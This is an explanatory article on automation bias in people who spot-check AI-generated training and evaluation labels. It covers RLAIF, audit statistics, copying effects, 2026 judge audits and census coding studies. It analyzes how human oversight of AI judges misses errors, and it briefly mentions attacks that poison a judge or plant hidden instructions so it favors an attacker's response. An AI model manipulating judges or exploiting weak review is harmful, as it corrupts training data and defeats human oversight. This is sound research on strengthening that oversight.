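# Automation bias in human reviewers of AI-generated labels

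## What people do when they check machine-made labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in pilots who worked with cockpit computers. It has since become a concern in producing data for artificial intelligence, because AI models now assign many of the labels that developers use to train and evaluate other models. Developers ask human reviewers to check samples of these labels. If reviewers mostly repeat the machine's labels, their approval adds very little information.

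A label is a judgment attached to an item of data. It may be a category (this e-mail is spam), a number (this summary deserves 7 out of 10) or a preference (answer A is better than answer B). An AI labeler is a model that assigns such labels, and it is usually called an AI judge when it rates the outputs of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C). A language model with parameters θ takes n samples X<sub>n</sub> and a context C, which holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples, and returns a result R. One sample yields a score or verdict, two yield a comparison, and more than two yield a ranking. Rewriting the instructions changes C and can change the label given to the same answer, so a reviewer who checks labels is checking the model and its instructions together.

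### From a verdict to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, crowdworkers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model make the comparisons that concerned harm. One model wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke bad behavior. A feedback model then received the conversation, the answers as options (A) and (B), and one written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle asked for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to A and B as the label.

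The training data combined 182,831 AI-generated comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. A preference model (also called a reward model) was trained on this mixture to give any single answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant so that its answers earned higher scores. People wrote the principles and a few examples, but no person labeled an answer as harmful or harmless for this training.

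The second founding study, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, shows what a single label does inside the reward model. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Suppose the labeler puts 0.6 on answer 1 and 0.4 on answer 2, and the reward model scores the answers r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>. A softmax turns the scores into a probability,

q = e<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>),

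and training lowers the cross-entropy −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). For this one pair the minimum lies at q = 0.6, where answer 1 scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above answer 2. If answer 1 is in fact the harmful one, training has just raised its score relative to the safe one, and probably the scores of similar answers too. A confident mistake does more damage: with 0.95 on the wrong answer the gap grows to about 2.9. Bai and colleagues ran into overconfident labels when they let the feedback model write out its reasoning first, since it then gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. They got better behavior from the trained model by forcing these into the range from 40 to 60 percent.

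Lee and colleagues found that replacing human feedback with AI feedback still produced results people liked. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's. The researchers also measured how often the AI labeler and a human annotator chose the same answer from a pair. The annotators had made their choices for earlier datasets, so they could not have seen the AI's. For summaries, though, the researchers left out close calls by keeping only pairs on which the annotators had been highly confident.

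The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls AI feedback a default method. It puts the price of one preference, as of 2026, at a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from an AI model. At those prices, the 182,831 comparisons about harm would cost at least $183,000 from people and under $1,900 from a model. A developer who paid people to read every machine label would lose most of that saving, which is a large part of why developers tend to rely on spot-checks.

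*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the institute Ai2, describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. GPT models judged part of the preference data. During reinforcement learning on open-ended chat, another model, Qwen3 32B, gave each response a score between 0 and 1, often without a reference answer. These scores go straight into training, so a reviewer who wants to check them has to sample from the training run. Anthropic also still works from written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains at length the company's intentions for its model Claude, and Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to make training data, including rankings of possible responses. Some developers have a model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences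 as the two dominant forms of feedback in fields where no program can verify the answer.

The textbook's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while the reverse is true of AI preference data. In *Olmo 3*, for example, the GPT judge tended to pick longer answers, and training on such preferences makes models wordier. The developers therefore filtered the chat data so that the two answers in a pair differed in length by no more than 100 tokens (word fragments). A reviewer who reads one pair at a time could easily miss this bias, because each verdict for a longer answer may look defensible and the pattern shows only across many pairs.

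### What a spot-check is for

Developers may want a spot-check for three different reasons, and a reviewer who serves one of them well can fail another.

One reason to check machine-made labels is to estimate their error rate, so that the developer can decide whether a batch is fit for use. This requires a random sample and reviewers who judge each item independently of its existing label, because favoring the machine's answer makes the error rate look lower than it is. Individual reviewer mistakes matter less for this purpose, provided the developer knows how often reviewers accept wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones.

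Reviewing a small sample does little to correct a dataset. A sample of 1,000 from Bai and colleagues' comparisons about harm covers about half of one percent of them, so correcting it would leave the training data almost unchanged. Correction is worthwhile where people review everything, or where the developer can pick out the doubtful items. The textbook cites work that routes the hardest items to people and most of the rest to a model. Reviewers then have to notice wrong labels, replace them with the right ones, and leave correct labels alone.

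The remaining purpose of checking is to detect a compromised labeler, one whose labels someone or something has manipulated to serve an end its operator did not choose, for instance by poisoning its training data. Al Masoud and colleagues list several attacks that manipulate AI judges, including hidden instructions that make a judge select the attacker's preferred response. Manipulated labels may be few, and whoever manipulated them has an interest in making them look reasonable, so a sample that is adequate for estimating the error rate can be close to useless for detecting them. If one label in a thousand is manipulated, a random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the manipulated labels, the chance of finding any falls to about 22%.

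### One wrong label under three procedures

Bai and colleagues give an example of a harmful exchange in which a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and an assistant recommends an app for it. Suppose an AI labeler marks this answer harmless and adds a rationale (its stated reason for the label) that people often test the security of home networks.

In approve-or-reject review, the screen shows the exchange, the label with its rationale, and two buttons. If a reviewer reads the answer and disagrees with the label, they click "reject", and the item leaves the dataset or goes back for a new label. If the label is wrong but the reviewer only glances at the word "harmless", finds the rationale sensible and clicks "approve", the mistake stays in the dataset and is recorded as confirmed by a person. The record doesn't show whether the reviewer thought hard before agreeing.

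**Edit.** The reviewer sees the label in a field they can change. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) study this arrangement, usually called pre-annotation, in *Bias in the Loop*. To correct the wifi label, the reviewer has to open the field, choose "harmful" and perhaps enter a type of harm or a justification, but they can accept it by just moving on. An edit gives the developer more information than a rejection because it includes the replacement label, but it also takes more work, which the reviewer has to do only when they disagree with the label.

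In **blind relabeling**, the reviewer sees the exchange and the labeling instructions, but not the machine's label or rationale, and chooses "harmless" or "harmful". A program then compares the two labels. If they differ, the item goes to adjudication, where a further judgment, often by a more senior person, settles which label stands. The procedure is slower because every item needs a full judgment and some need two. It can also miss errors, because the reviewer may misread the exchange or make the same mistake as the machine and label the app innocent. With two categories, even a reviewer who guesses at random will agree with the machine half the time.

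Approving, rejecting and editing are all forms of shown-label review. Survey statisticians faced the same choice between shown-label review and blind relabeling when they checked how clerks had coded people's answers. They call the first dependent verification and the second independent verification.

### Counting caught and missed errors

Under any procedure, each reviewed label falls into one of four cells. In blind relabeling, a disagreement counts as a flag. The numbers below are for an invented batch of 1,000 labels, 50 of which are wrong.

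| | Reviewer accepts the label | Reviewer flags the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right (950)** | correct acceptance: 931 | false alarm: 19 |
| **Label is wrong (50)** | missed error: 20 | caught error: 30 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels that the reviewer flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Beck and colleagues call missed errors undercorrection and needless changes to correct labels overcorrection. Prevalence is the share of wrong labels in the batch, here 5%.

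A single summary figure hides most of this. The reviewer in the table judged 96.1% of the labels correctly, but a reviewer who approved everything would have scored 95%. The reviewer also raised 49 flags, close to the true total of 50 errors. A developer who counted flags would therefore get nearly the right error rate, but only by luck, because the 19 false flags nearly offset the 20 missed errors. Correction also removes fewer errors than the catch rate suggests. If every flag reverses a two-way label, the reviewer fixes 30 labels and makes 19 correct ones wrong, so the batch goes from 50 wrong labels to 39.

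Neither rate can come from the review records alone. Someone has to know, from an independent source, which labels were wrong.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

The table records missed errors but not why reviewers missed them. Researchers distinguish several causes, using categories that come largely from aviation.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots used automated aids, described automation bias as using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of searching attentively. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the crew overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. In an error of commission, the crew follows the system's recommendation although other instruments contradict it. The wifi label can produce either error, depending on how the tool displays it. If the tool marks only the answers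 it classifies as harmful, a reviewer who passes over the unmarked answer commits an error of omission. If the tool prints "harmless" beside the answer, a reviewer who accepts that label even though the text of the exchange plainly contradicts it commits an error of commission. The term also appears in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which says that people overseeing high-risk AI systems should remain aware of this tendency.

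Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct labels in a row may stop opening the longer answers, and so approve the label on the wifi exchange without reading it. In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping and rooted in attention. Laboratory studies have found complacency mainly in people who were doing other tasks at the same time. The distinction is still useful in a labeling audit, because complacency affects whether a reviewer looks at the evidence, while automation bias can also affect a reviewer who looks but gives the machine's label more weight than the evidence.

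Anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward a value seen beforehand, can happen without a machine and even when nobody trusts the source of the value. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. Similarly, a reviewer who rates harm from 0 to 10 might read the wifi exchange with care, reject the machine's score of 1, and still settle on 4 where a colleague who had seen no score would have given 7. The records would show a correction, even though the machine's score had pulled the reviewer's rating down.

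Beck and colleagues borrow four principles from research on dependent verification to explain why people accept a label they are shown. People try to save mental effort, and they use shortcuts such as first impressions. They also rely on their liking for or trust in a source instead of reasoning, and they expect a system's output to follow some logic, even where its errors are arbitrary. Only the first two principles would apply about equally to a label from a trusted colleague and one from a program the reviewer dislikes. Beck and colleagues also note that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often become averse to it, even when it outperforms humans overall. Such reviewers may catch more errors but also overturn correct labels.

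Counting missed errors is not enough to tell these causes apart. An experimenter can also attribute the same label to a person or to a machine, vary how reliable the earlier labels were, or record whether the reviewer opened the full text. In blind relabeling, reviewers don't see the machine's label, so they can't anchor on it or adopt it. This doesn't stop tired reviewers from labeling carelessly, but their carelessness will tend to show up as disagreement with the machine, whereas it would look like agreement if they had been shown the label.

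## How seeing the machine's label distorts an audit's figures

An audit of machine-made labels usually reports either the share of labels that reviewers flagged or the share they agreed with. Developers read the first as an error rate and the second as a measure of the machine's quality. Both figures depend on how the reviewers worked as well as on the labels, and simple algebra gives the size of the resulting distortion.

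### From flags to an error rate

Let e be the prevalence of wrong labels, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Wrong labels make up a share e of the batch and reviewers flag a fraction c of them, which contributes ec. Right labels make up the remaining 1 − e, and reviewers mistakenly flag a fraction f of those. Together,

flagged share = ec + (1 − e)f.

If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors and flag 2% of the correct labels, they will flag 68 labels, 50 wrong and 18 correct. A developer who treats flags as errors will estimate the error rate at 6.8% when it is 10%, and 50 wrong labels will stay in the data. A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 8.4% with 1,000 reviewed labels, which already excludes the true rate, and narrows to about 6.3% to 7.3% with 10,000.

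An audit can also overstate the error rate. False alarms and missed errors cancel when (1 − e)f = e(1 − c), or e = f/(1 − c + f), which is about 3.8% for these reviewers. If the true error rate were lower than that, they would report too high a figure, and they would report 2% even for a batch with no errors. For the reviewer in the earlier table, the two cancel at about 4.8%, close to that batch's actual rate of 5%.

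The audit also understates differences between batches, because the flagged share rises by only c − f, here 0.48 points, for each percentage point of real error. If a new version of the labeler doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises only from 6.8% to 11.6%.

A developer who knows both rates can undo the distortion:

e = (flagged share − f) / (c − f),

which here gives (0.068 − 0.02)/0.48 = 0.10. Epidemiologists correct the apparent prevalence of a disease for an imperfect test in the same way. The difficulty lies in knowing c, which developers can estimate by planting known errors among the reviewed items. A bad guess carries straight through: someone who believed that these reviewers caught 80% of errors would arrive at 6.2%.

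### Copying and agreement

Reviewers miss errors for many reasons, and copying is the easiest to model. Suppose that a reviewer who sees the machine's label adopts it without an independent judgment with probability a, the copying rate, and otherwise judges as they would have done blind. Let A be the agreement they would reach in blind relabeling. Copied labels always match the machine's and the others match at the rate A, so

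observed agreement = a + (1 − a)A.

With A = 70% and a = 0.5, observed agreement is 50% + 35% = 85%. Copying halves the number of disagreements, from 30 in every hundred labels to 15.

Copying the machine's label multiplies both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by 1 − a, where a is the share of labels copied, because a reviewer who copies flags neither wrong labels nor right ones. The reviewers in the previous example might therefore be quite capable. Working blind, they might catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 3.2% of right labels, and so disagree with the machine on 109 labels in 1,000. If they copy 37.5% of the time, they disagree on 68.

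Solving the same equation for A gives (observed agreement − a)/(1 − a). An audit that reports 96% agreement is compatible with very different reviewers:

| Copying rate | Agreement the same reviewers would reach blind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 60% |

Many audits also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce; 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Copying the machine's label inflates kappa too. With two equally common categories, chance produces 50% agreement, so when copying raises agreement from 70% to 85%, kappa rises from 0.4 to 0.7, by the same rule as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

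### Several reviewers who saw the same label

Reviewers who see the machine's label can agree with each other often even if they know nothing about the task. This matters because developers often give each item to several reviewers and take agreement among them as a sign that they are right. If such reviewers copy the label 80% of the time and otherwise toss a coin between two categories, each gives the machine's label on 90% of items, and any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the machine uses both categories equally often, that is a kappa of 0.64, which researchers commonly describe as substantial agreement. Without the label, the same reviewers would toss a coin for every item and agree half the time, with a kappa of 0.

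A majority vote doesn't correct the bias from showing reviewers the machine's label. Voting improves on a single reviewer when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch 70% of wrong labels if they worked blind. A majority of the three would catch 78%. If they see the label and copy it half the time, each catches 35% and the majority only 28%. A majority of five such reviewers catches even fewer, 24%, because each voter is more likely to accept a wrong label than to flag it.

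Even these figures assume that reviewers copy the machine's label on different items. A label that looks plausible to one reviewer will probably look plausible to the next, so their misses will tend to coincide. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports this pattern among 14 language models that checked machine-generated outputs. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among them could have caught those errors. If their misses had been independent, each model would have had to miss about 91% of invalid labels to produce that overlap, and there would have been almost no invalid labels that all 14 caught. Yet all 14 caught the same 2%. These validators were not people, and they may have missed the same labels because some items were hard, without any copying. But a vote among human reviewers can't catch errors they all miss either.

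"Independent" review sometimes means only that the reviewers worked separately, which stops them from copying each other but not from copying the machine. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, two people reviewed each paper without seeing each other's evaluations, but both rated the same machine output for accuracy and support. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, raters worked in duplicate and saw the model's answers beside the original registry text. They were instructed to check every outcome against that text, which should reduce copying.

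Extra reviewers help reduce ordinary noise. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) had three people score each of 198 chatbot answers and compared the average with an AI judge's score. The correlations were moderate, at 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful, but higher than those between individual raters. The researchers think this is probably because averaging smooths out individual quirks. Averaging would not remove a pull toward a score that all the raters have seen, because they would share that pull.

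### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Copying the machine's label does subtler harm when developers use the audit to correct a statistic. The best-known method for this is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2023. It combines a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers is harmless. An AI judge labels 10,000 answers. The judge and human reviewers both label another 500, drawn at random from the same source. Then

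estimate = judge's share on the 10,000 − (judge's share on the 500 − reviewers' share on the 500).

The expression in brackets measures how far the judge overshoots. If the judge calls 70% of answers harmless in both sets and the reviewers call 60% harmless, the estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%. An inaccurate judge only widens the confidence interval, but the human labels have to be right on average because the method treats them as the truth.

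Now let the reviewers see the judge's labels and copy half of them. Where they copy, their share of "harmless" is the judge's 70%, and where they judge for themselves it is 60%, so overall they report 65%. The measured overshoot falls from 10 points to 5 and the estimate comes out at 65%. In general,

estimate = judge's share − (1 − a)(judge's share − true share).

The confidence interval doesn't reveal the bias introduced when reviewers copy the judge's labels. Its width depends mostly on how much the judge and the reviewers differ from item to item, and copying removes many of those differences. Suppose the judge wrongly calls 15% of the answers harmless and another 5% harmful. With accurate blind reviewers, the estimate is 60% plus or minus 3.9 points. With reviewers who copy half the time, it is 65% plus or minus 2.9 points, so the interval is narrower but doesn't contain the true value.

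The method's gain can be modest even with clean labels. In this example, the 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of error of plus or minus 4.3 points. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) caution in *Validating LLMs in social science* that improvements from such corrections tend to be small and are not guaranteed in any particular case.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a gap of the kind that such corrections use. Based on an AI judge's labels, 56.6% of genuine apologies merely deflected. When one of the researchers relabeled a slice of the data blind, the figure was 68.8%. If that researcher had seen the judge's labels and copied half of them, the 12.2-point gap would have shrunk to about 6 points. Even the blind comparison is an unreliable basis for a correction. The interval around the human figure runs from 44.4% to 85.8%, about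 what 11 items out of 16 would give, and the researcher took the first rows of each file, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random sample.

### What the copying model assumes

The formulas' weakest assumption is that the copying rate, *a*, is constant. Copying changes an audit's result only on items where the reviewer would have disagreed with the machine had they not seen its label. Suppose a reviewer has 70% blind agreement and copies 30% of labels overall. The formula predicts 79% observed agreement. If they copy only on easy items where they would have agreed anyway, observed agreement stays at 70%. If they copy 80% of the labels they would have disputed and about 9% of the others, the overall copying rate is still 30%, but observed agreement is 94%. Even an accurate average copying rate is therefore not enough to correct an audit.

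Prediction-powered inference is also sensitive to which labels reviewers copy. In the example above, if reviewers accept every "harmless" label but carefully check every "harmful" one, they find the judge's 5% of false alarms and none of its 15% of false reassurances. The correction then has the wrong sign and raises the estimate to 75%, further from the true 60% than the judge's own 70%. The same problem could affect *LLMpedia* (2026), in which a human expert saw an AI judge's verdict on each of 99 factual claims and said whether they agreed. The paper reports that the disagreements largely cancel out in aggregate, which is reassuring only if the expert was equally ready to overturn every kind of verdict.

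The model also treats reviewers as either copying a label or ignoring it. With numerical scores, they may adjust only partway. If they move a fraction a of the way from their own score toward the machine's, the average gap shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a. Reviewers who distrust the machine might flag more than they would without seeing its labels, which amounts to a negative copying rate.

A more serious objection is that agreement can rise for a good reason. After reading the machine's rationale, a reviewer may notice a line they would have overlooked, and agree because the machine is right. The formula would count this as copying. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish copying from justified agreement, so when an audit's reviewers saw the labels, we can say only that its figure may be inflated by an unknown amount.

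### Human audits of AI judges published in 2026

*DiffSpot* (2026) tests whether models can spot small changes between two screenshots of a web page. Three volunteers checked 477 of an AI judge's verdicts on the models' answers. They saw the screenshots, a description of the real change, and the judge's verdict and reasoning. The majority upheld 97.1% of the verdicts, but all three volunteers gave the same answer in only 84.7% of cases. Since the majority overruled the judge in only 2.9% of cases, there were at least 12% in which one volunteer thought the judge was wrong and was outvoted by the other two.

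*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) had five annotators mark each of an AI judge's 254 scores, together with its reasoning, as reasonable or unreasonable. The annotators saw the judge's score but not which system had written each report. Of their 1,270 judgments, 32 were "unreasonable", spread over 29 scores, so a majority rejected at most one score. Asking whether a score is reasonable also sets a lower bar than asking whether annotators agree with it, since they may find a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one.

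A reviewer who goes back to the underlying evidence can catch mistakes that an automated check misses. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that scored analyses of brain connectivity. The agent counted any statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the effect ran in the wrong direction. The automated review missed this mistake, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot of the results. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers catch such mistakes.

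Some teams hide the judge's decisions from their reviewers. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in computer security labeled 50 reported software vulnerabilities without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48, or 96%. They could not have copied the judge's labels, but with only 50 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%. The team then checked every finding that the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one false acceptance. This second check covered far more findings, but the reviewers knew that the judge had accepted each one.

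Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, studied whether chatbots refuse to help with research misconduct. Three people independently labeled 1,000 responses, 997 of which were usable. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, matched the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases they shared. Pairs of humans agreed on 90.5% to 93.2%, so the judges agreed with the human majority about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The researchers describe the labeling as independent but don't use the word "blinded".

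The gap between this 91% or so and the 97.1% in *DiffSpot* cannot be attributed to blinding, because the tasks differ too much. Even within *SciIntBench*, with the same judge, reviewers and procedure, GPT-5.5's agreement with people ranged from 77.7% on requests that partly disguised the misconduct to 99% on legitimate requests. *ATOD* (2026), in which one researcher audited 2,880 judge decisions about task-oriented dialogues, reports 94.0% agreement overall but 81.6% on whether an unprompted suggestion was beneficial. Isolating the effect of blinding requires an experiment that randomly assigns which reviewers see the label.

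Hiding the machine's verdict can be simple. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), an annotator labeled 400 claims through a web page that showed the information the judge had received, but not its label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. The researchers also shuffled the claims so that their order gave no clues. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two researchers checked AI-assisted reference labels blind. A colleague then settled every disagreement using their answer sheets and the source documents, without the answer keys. Withholding the keys matters because an adjudicator who sees the machine's answer can copy it, even when the checkers worked blind. The two checkers agreed on 87% of the 15 links between documents that both had labeled.

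No survey seems to have counted how often audits of AI judges report whether the reviewers saw the AI's verdict. The nearest count is from medicine, where *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that 24 of 31 studies lacked blinding. Surveys of AI-made labels have mostly covered whether anyone checked the labels at all. Desai and colleagues examined 50 measurement tasks in social science papers and found 30 in which researchers compared the model's output with human data and 8 with no reported validation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) sorts 33 papers on five dimensions, which include whether they compared the judge with human or reference labels but do not include blinding.

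Even basic facts about human evaluations often go unreported. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 language-technology papers by hand and many more with the help of a model. They found that only around half included the guidelines for the human raters or justified the choice of qualities to rate. A reporting checklist could fix this with little effort. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose one for AI judges, with 45 questions on matters such as the prompt, the cost and the validity of the scores. The questions cover how developers evaluated the judge, but not whether the people who checked it had already seen its answers.

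## What census and health-statistics offices measured

Statistical offices compared shown-label review with blind relabeling decades before there were AI labels to review. Clerks called coders read what people had written on census forms and death certificates and gave each entry a number from a long list of occupations, industries or diseases. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and that error rates between 10 and 20% were not unusual for occupation and industry. Other clerks checked the codes, and in the 1960s the offices' statisticians began measuring how many errors the checkers missed.

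### The 1965 Swedish census

Statistics Sweden more or less took for granted the practice of showing reviewers the original codes until evaluations from the US Census Bureau cast doubt on it. In 1967, researchers took a sample of census forms that had already been reviewed and had three especially skilled coders code them independently. If at least two chose the same code, that code became the standard. The researchers could then count the errors in the original codes and those left after review.

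A person's relationship to the head of the household was one of the easy variables to code. In one subsample, the original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 codes, and review cut these to 9, a reduction of 53%. Industry was much harder because it needed a three-digit code. The original coders had made 80 errors in 548 industry codes, and review cut these by 34% to 53, which left about one code in ten wrong.

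These percentages are net reductions in errors, not the share of errors that reviewers caught, because reviewers may also have changed some correct codes to wrong ones. The standard was uncertain for industry too, since the three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the cases. Some of the 80 "errors" matched the answer of one skilled coder whom the other two had outvoted, and Lyberg thinks the study probably makes review look less effective than it was. Still, Statistics Sweden adopted a rule of thumb that reviewers leave half of all wrong codes unchanged.

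Reviewing the 1965 census cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg didn't consider the money wasted, because he believed the existence of a checking program had a good effect on everyone involved in the coding.

### Six coders for each death certificate

A more detailed comparison comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics, which assigned disease codes to the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, selected 30 of the 472 batches the office processed between July 1974 and March 1975. They used the office's existing 10% quality-control sample from each batch, for a total of 8,973 certificates and about 27,700 codes.

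Three clerks had already coded each of these certificates independently. One was the production coder, whose codes went into the national statistics, and the other two coded only the sample. Harris and French added three more people:

- a reviewer who saw the production coder's codes
- an expert who saw the codes of the production coder and one of the sample coders
- an expert who saw nobody's codes

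Six experts took turns in the two expert roles, with the batches assigned at random.

The experts who worked blind disagreed with the production coder on 5.37% of codes. Some of those disagreements were the experts' own mistakes, which Harris and French identified mainly from how the other coders had voted. Removing 303 such disagreements left 1,180 errors, or 4.27%, which they treat as the best estimate of the true rate. All three checking methods an office might use gave a lower figure.

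| Method | What the checker saw | Error rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert, own mistakes removed | certificate only | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority decides | certificate only | 3.75% |
| Shown-label review | certificate and production code | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, expert settles disagreements | certificate and both codes | 3.05% |

The figure for shown-label review was higher at first. The reviewers estimated the production coders' error rate at 4.24%, almost exactly the true rate. But they had caught only 811 of the 1,180 errors, or 69%, and had flagged 357 correct codes. The 369 missed errors and 357 false alarms nearly canceled out, as in the invented audits discussed earlier. If the office had adopted all of the reviewers' codes, as many as 726 errors would have remained, a net reduction of 38%.

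Harris and French then lowered the 4.24% to 3.67% because their study had used a stricter rule than usual. The study counted every change a reviewer made as an error, whereas in everyday work she could replace an ambiguous code with one she preferred without calling the original an error. Harris and French estimated that 156 of the errors came from this difference and subtracted them.

Even 3.67% probably makes shown-label review look better than it was in routine use. The reviewers knew that they were working on a special project and that others would examine their decisions, and they were under no time pressure. But in 1973, when the office relied on shown-label review to speed up processing, hardly anyone checked the reviewers, and the office paid significant cash awards to coders who produced above-average volumes. Agreeing with a code was also less work than changing it, since reviewers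 had to retype only the records they changed.

The office measured an error rate of 2.5% for 1973, when it used reviewers, and 3.2% for 1974, when it used three independent coders instead. The staff and instructions were virtually identical in both years. If the coding was equally good, the 1973 reviewers reported over a fifth fewer errors than independent coders would have found. A comparison of two years can't rule out other causes, but earlier studies that Harris and French cite also found that reviewers missed errors, between 30 and 70% of them depending on how difficult the coding was. Reviewers in the 1980 study missed 31%, near the low end of that range.

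### What the experts gained and lost by seeing earlier codes

The same six experts worked both with and without seeing earlier codes, so their results come close to a controlled comparison. When they saw the codes, the errors they correctly attributed to the production coder fell from 4.27% of codes to 3.60%, a drop of about 16%. The errors they wrongly attributed to the coder fell much more, from 303 to 140, or 54%.

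If the experts had simply copied the earlier codes, their corrections of the production coder's errors and their own mistakes would have fallen by the same proportion. Instead, their own mistakes fell by a larger proportion, so they seem to have used the codes partly to catch their own slips. This is some evidence that agreement can rise for good reasons when reviewers see a label. However, the comparison favors the experts who saw the codes. When two experts disagreed, Harris and French decided who was wrong by checking which one at least three of the other four coders supported, and the expert who saw the codes had already seen the work of two of those four.

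The lowest figure in the table, 3.05%, comes from a procedure that takes less expert time, in which two people code independently and an expert reviews only their disagreements. It has less to do with the influence of earlier codes. The production coder and the sample coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 codes, which left 2,055 for the experts. Among those, the experts found 852 production errors, or 3.05% of all codes. When the same experts reviewed every code, they put the production coder's error rate at 4.11%. About a quarter of the errors they reported were therefore in codes on which two people had independently agreed.

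If developers send only the disagreements to adjudication, blind relabeling of AI labels also misses the errors that the AI labeler and the reviewer share. Developers can estimate how many there are by having an expert label a random sample of the agreements as well.

### Whether the better coders should code or check

Offices usually gave the first round of coding to their weaker coders and the checking to their better ones. Lyberg argues for the opposite with an example. Suppose an office has two groups of coders of equal size, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 20%, and that review removes half of the errors whoever does it. If the weaker group codes and the better group checks, 20% × 0.5 = 10% of codes are wrong after review. If the better group codes and the weaker group checks, 10% × 0.5 = 5% are wrong.

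The example assumes that weaker coders remove as large a share of errors as better ones do. Lyberg says that this share was fairly stable in the Swedish evaluations, and the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. If the weaker group removes half of the errors it reviews, the better group would have to remove more than 75% for the usual arrangement to be better. Planners suggested having the better coders do the initial coding in both the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses, but Lyberg reports that managers resisted the idea.

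Harris and French also thought that the best coders belonged in production. They saw that this undermined shown-label review, because their own reviewers had done well partly by being among the best coders in the office. An office that moves its best coders to production has to choose its reviewers from the coders who are left. It could hire more people to check the reviewers, but that would use up much of the saving that makes shown-label review attractive.

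### The case against independent coding

Independent coding was harder to organize than review. An office had to hide the first code from the other coders by masking it, copying the form or having coders write on separate sheets, and then had to match the results. The US Census Bureau used three coders and a majority rule for its 1960 censuses, whose quality control Fasteau, Ingram and Minton described in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1964. For their 1970 censuses, the US and Sweden saved work by using a third coder only when the first two disagreed. Even this was too expensive for Statistics Sweden to use throughout the census. Independent checking also delayed feedback, so supervisors could be late to notice that a coder's work was getting worse.

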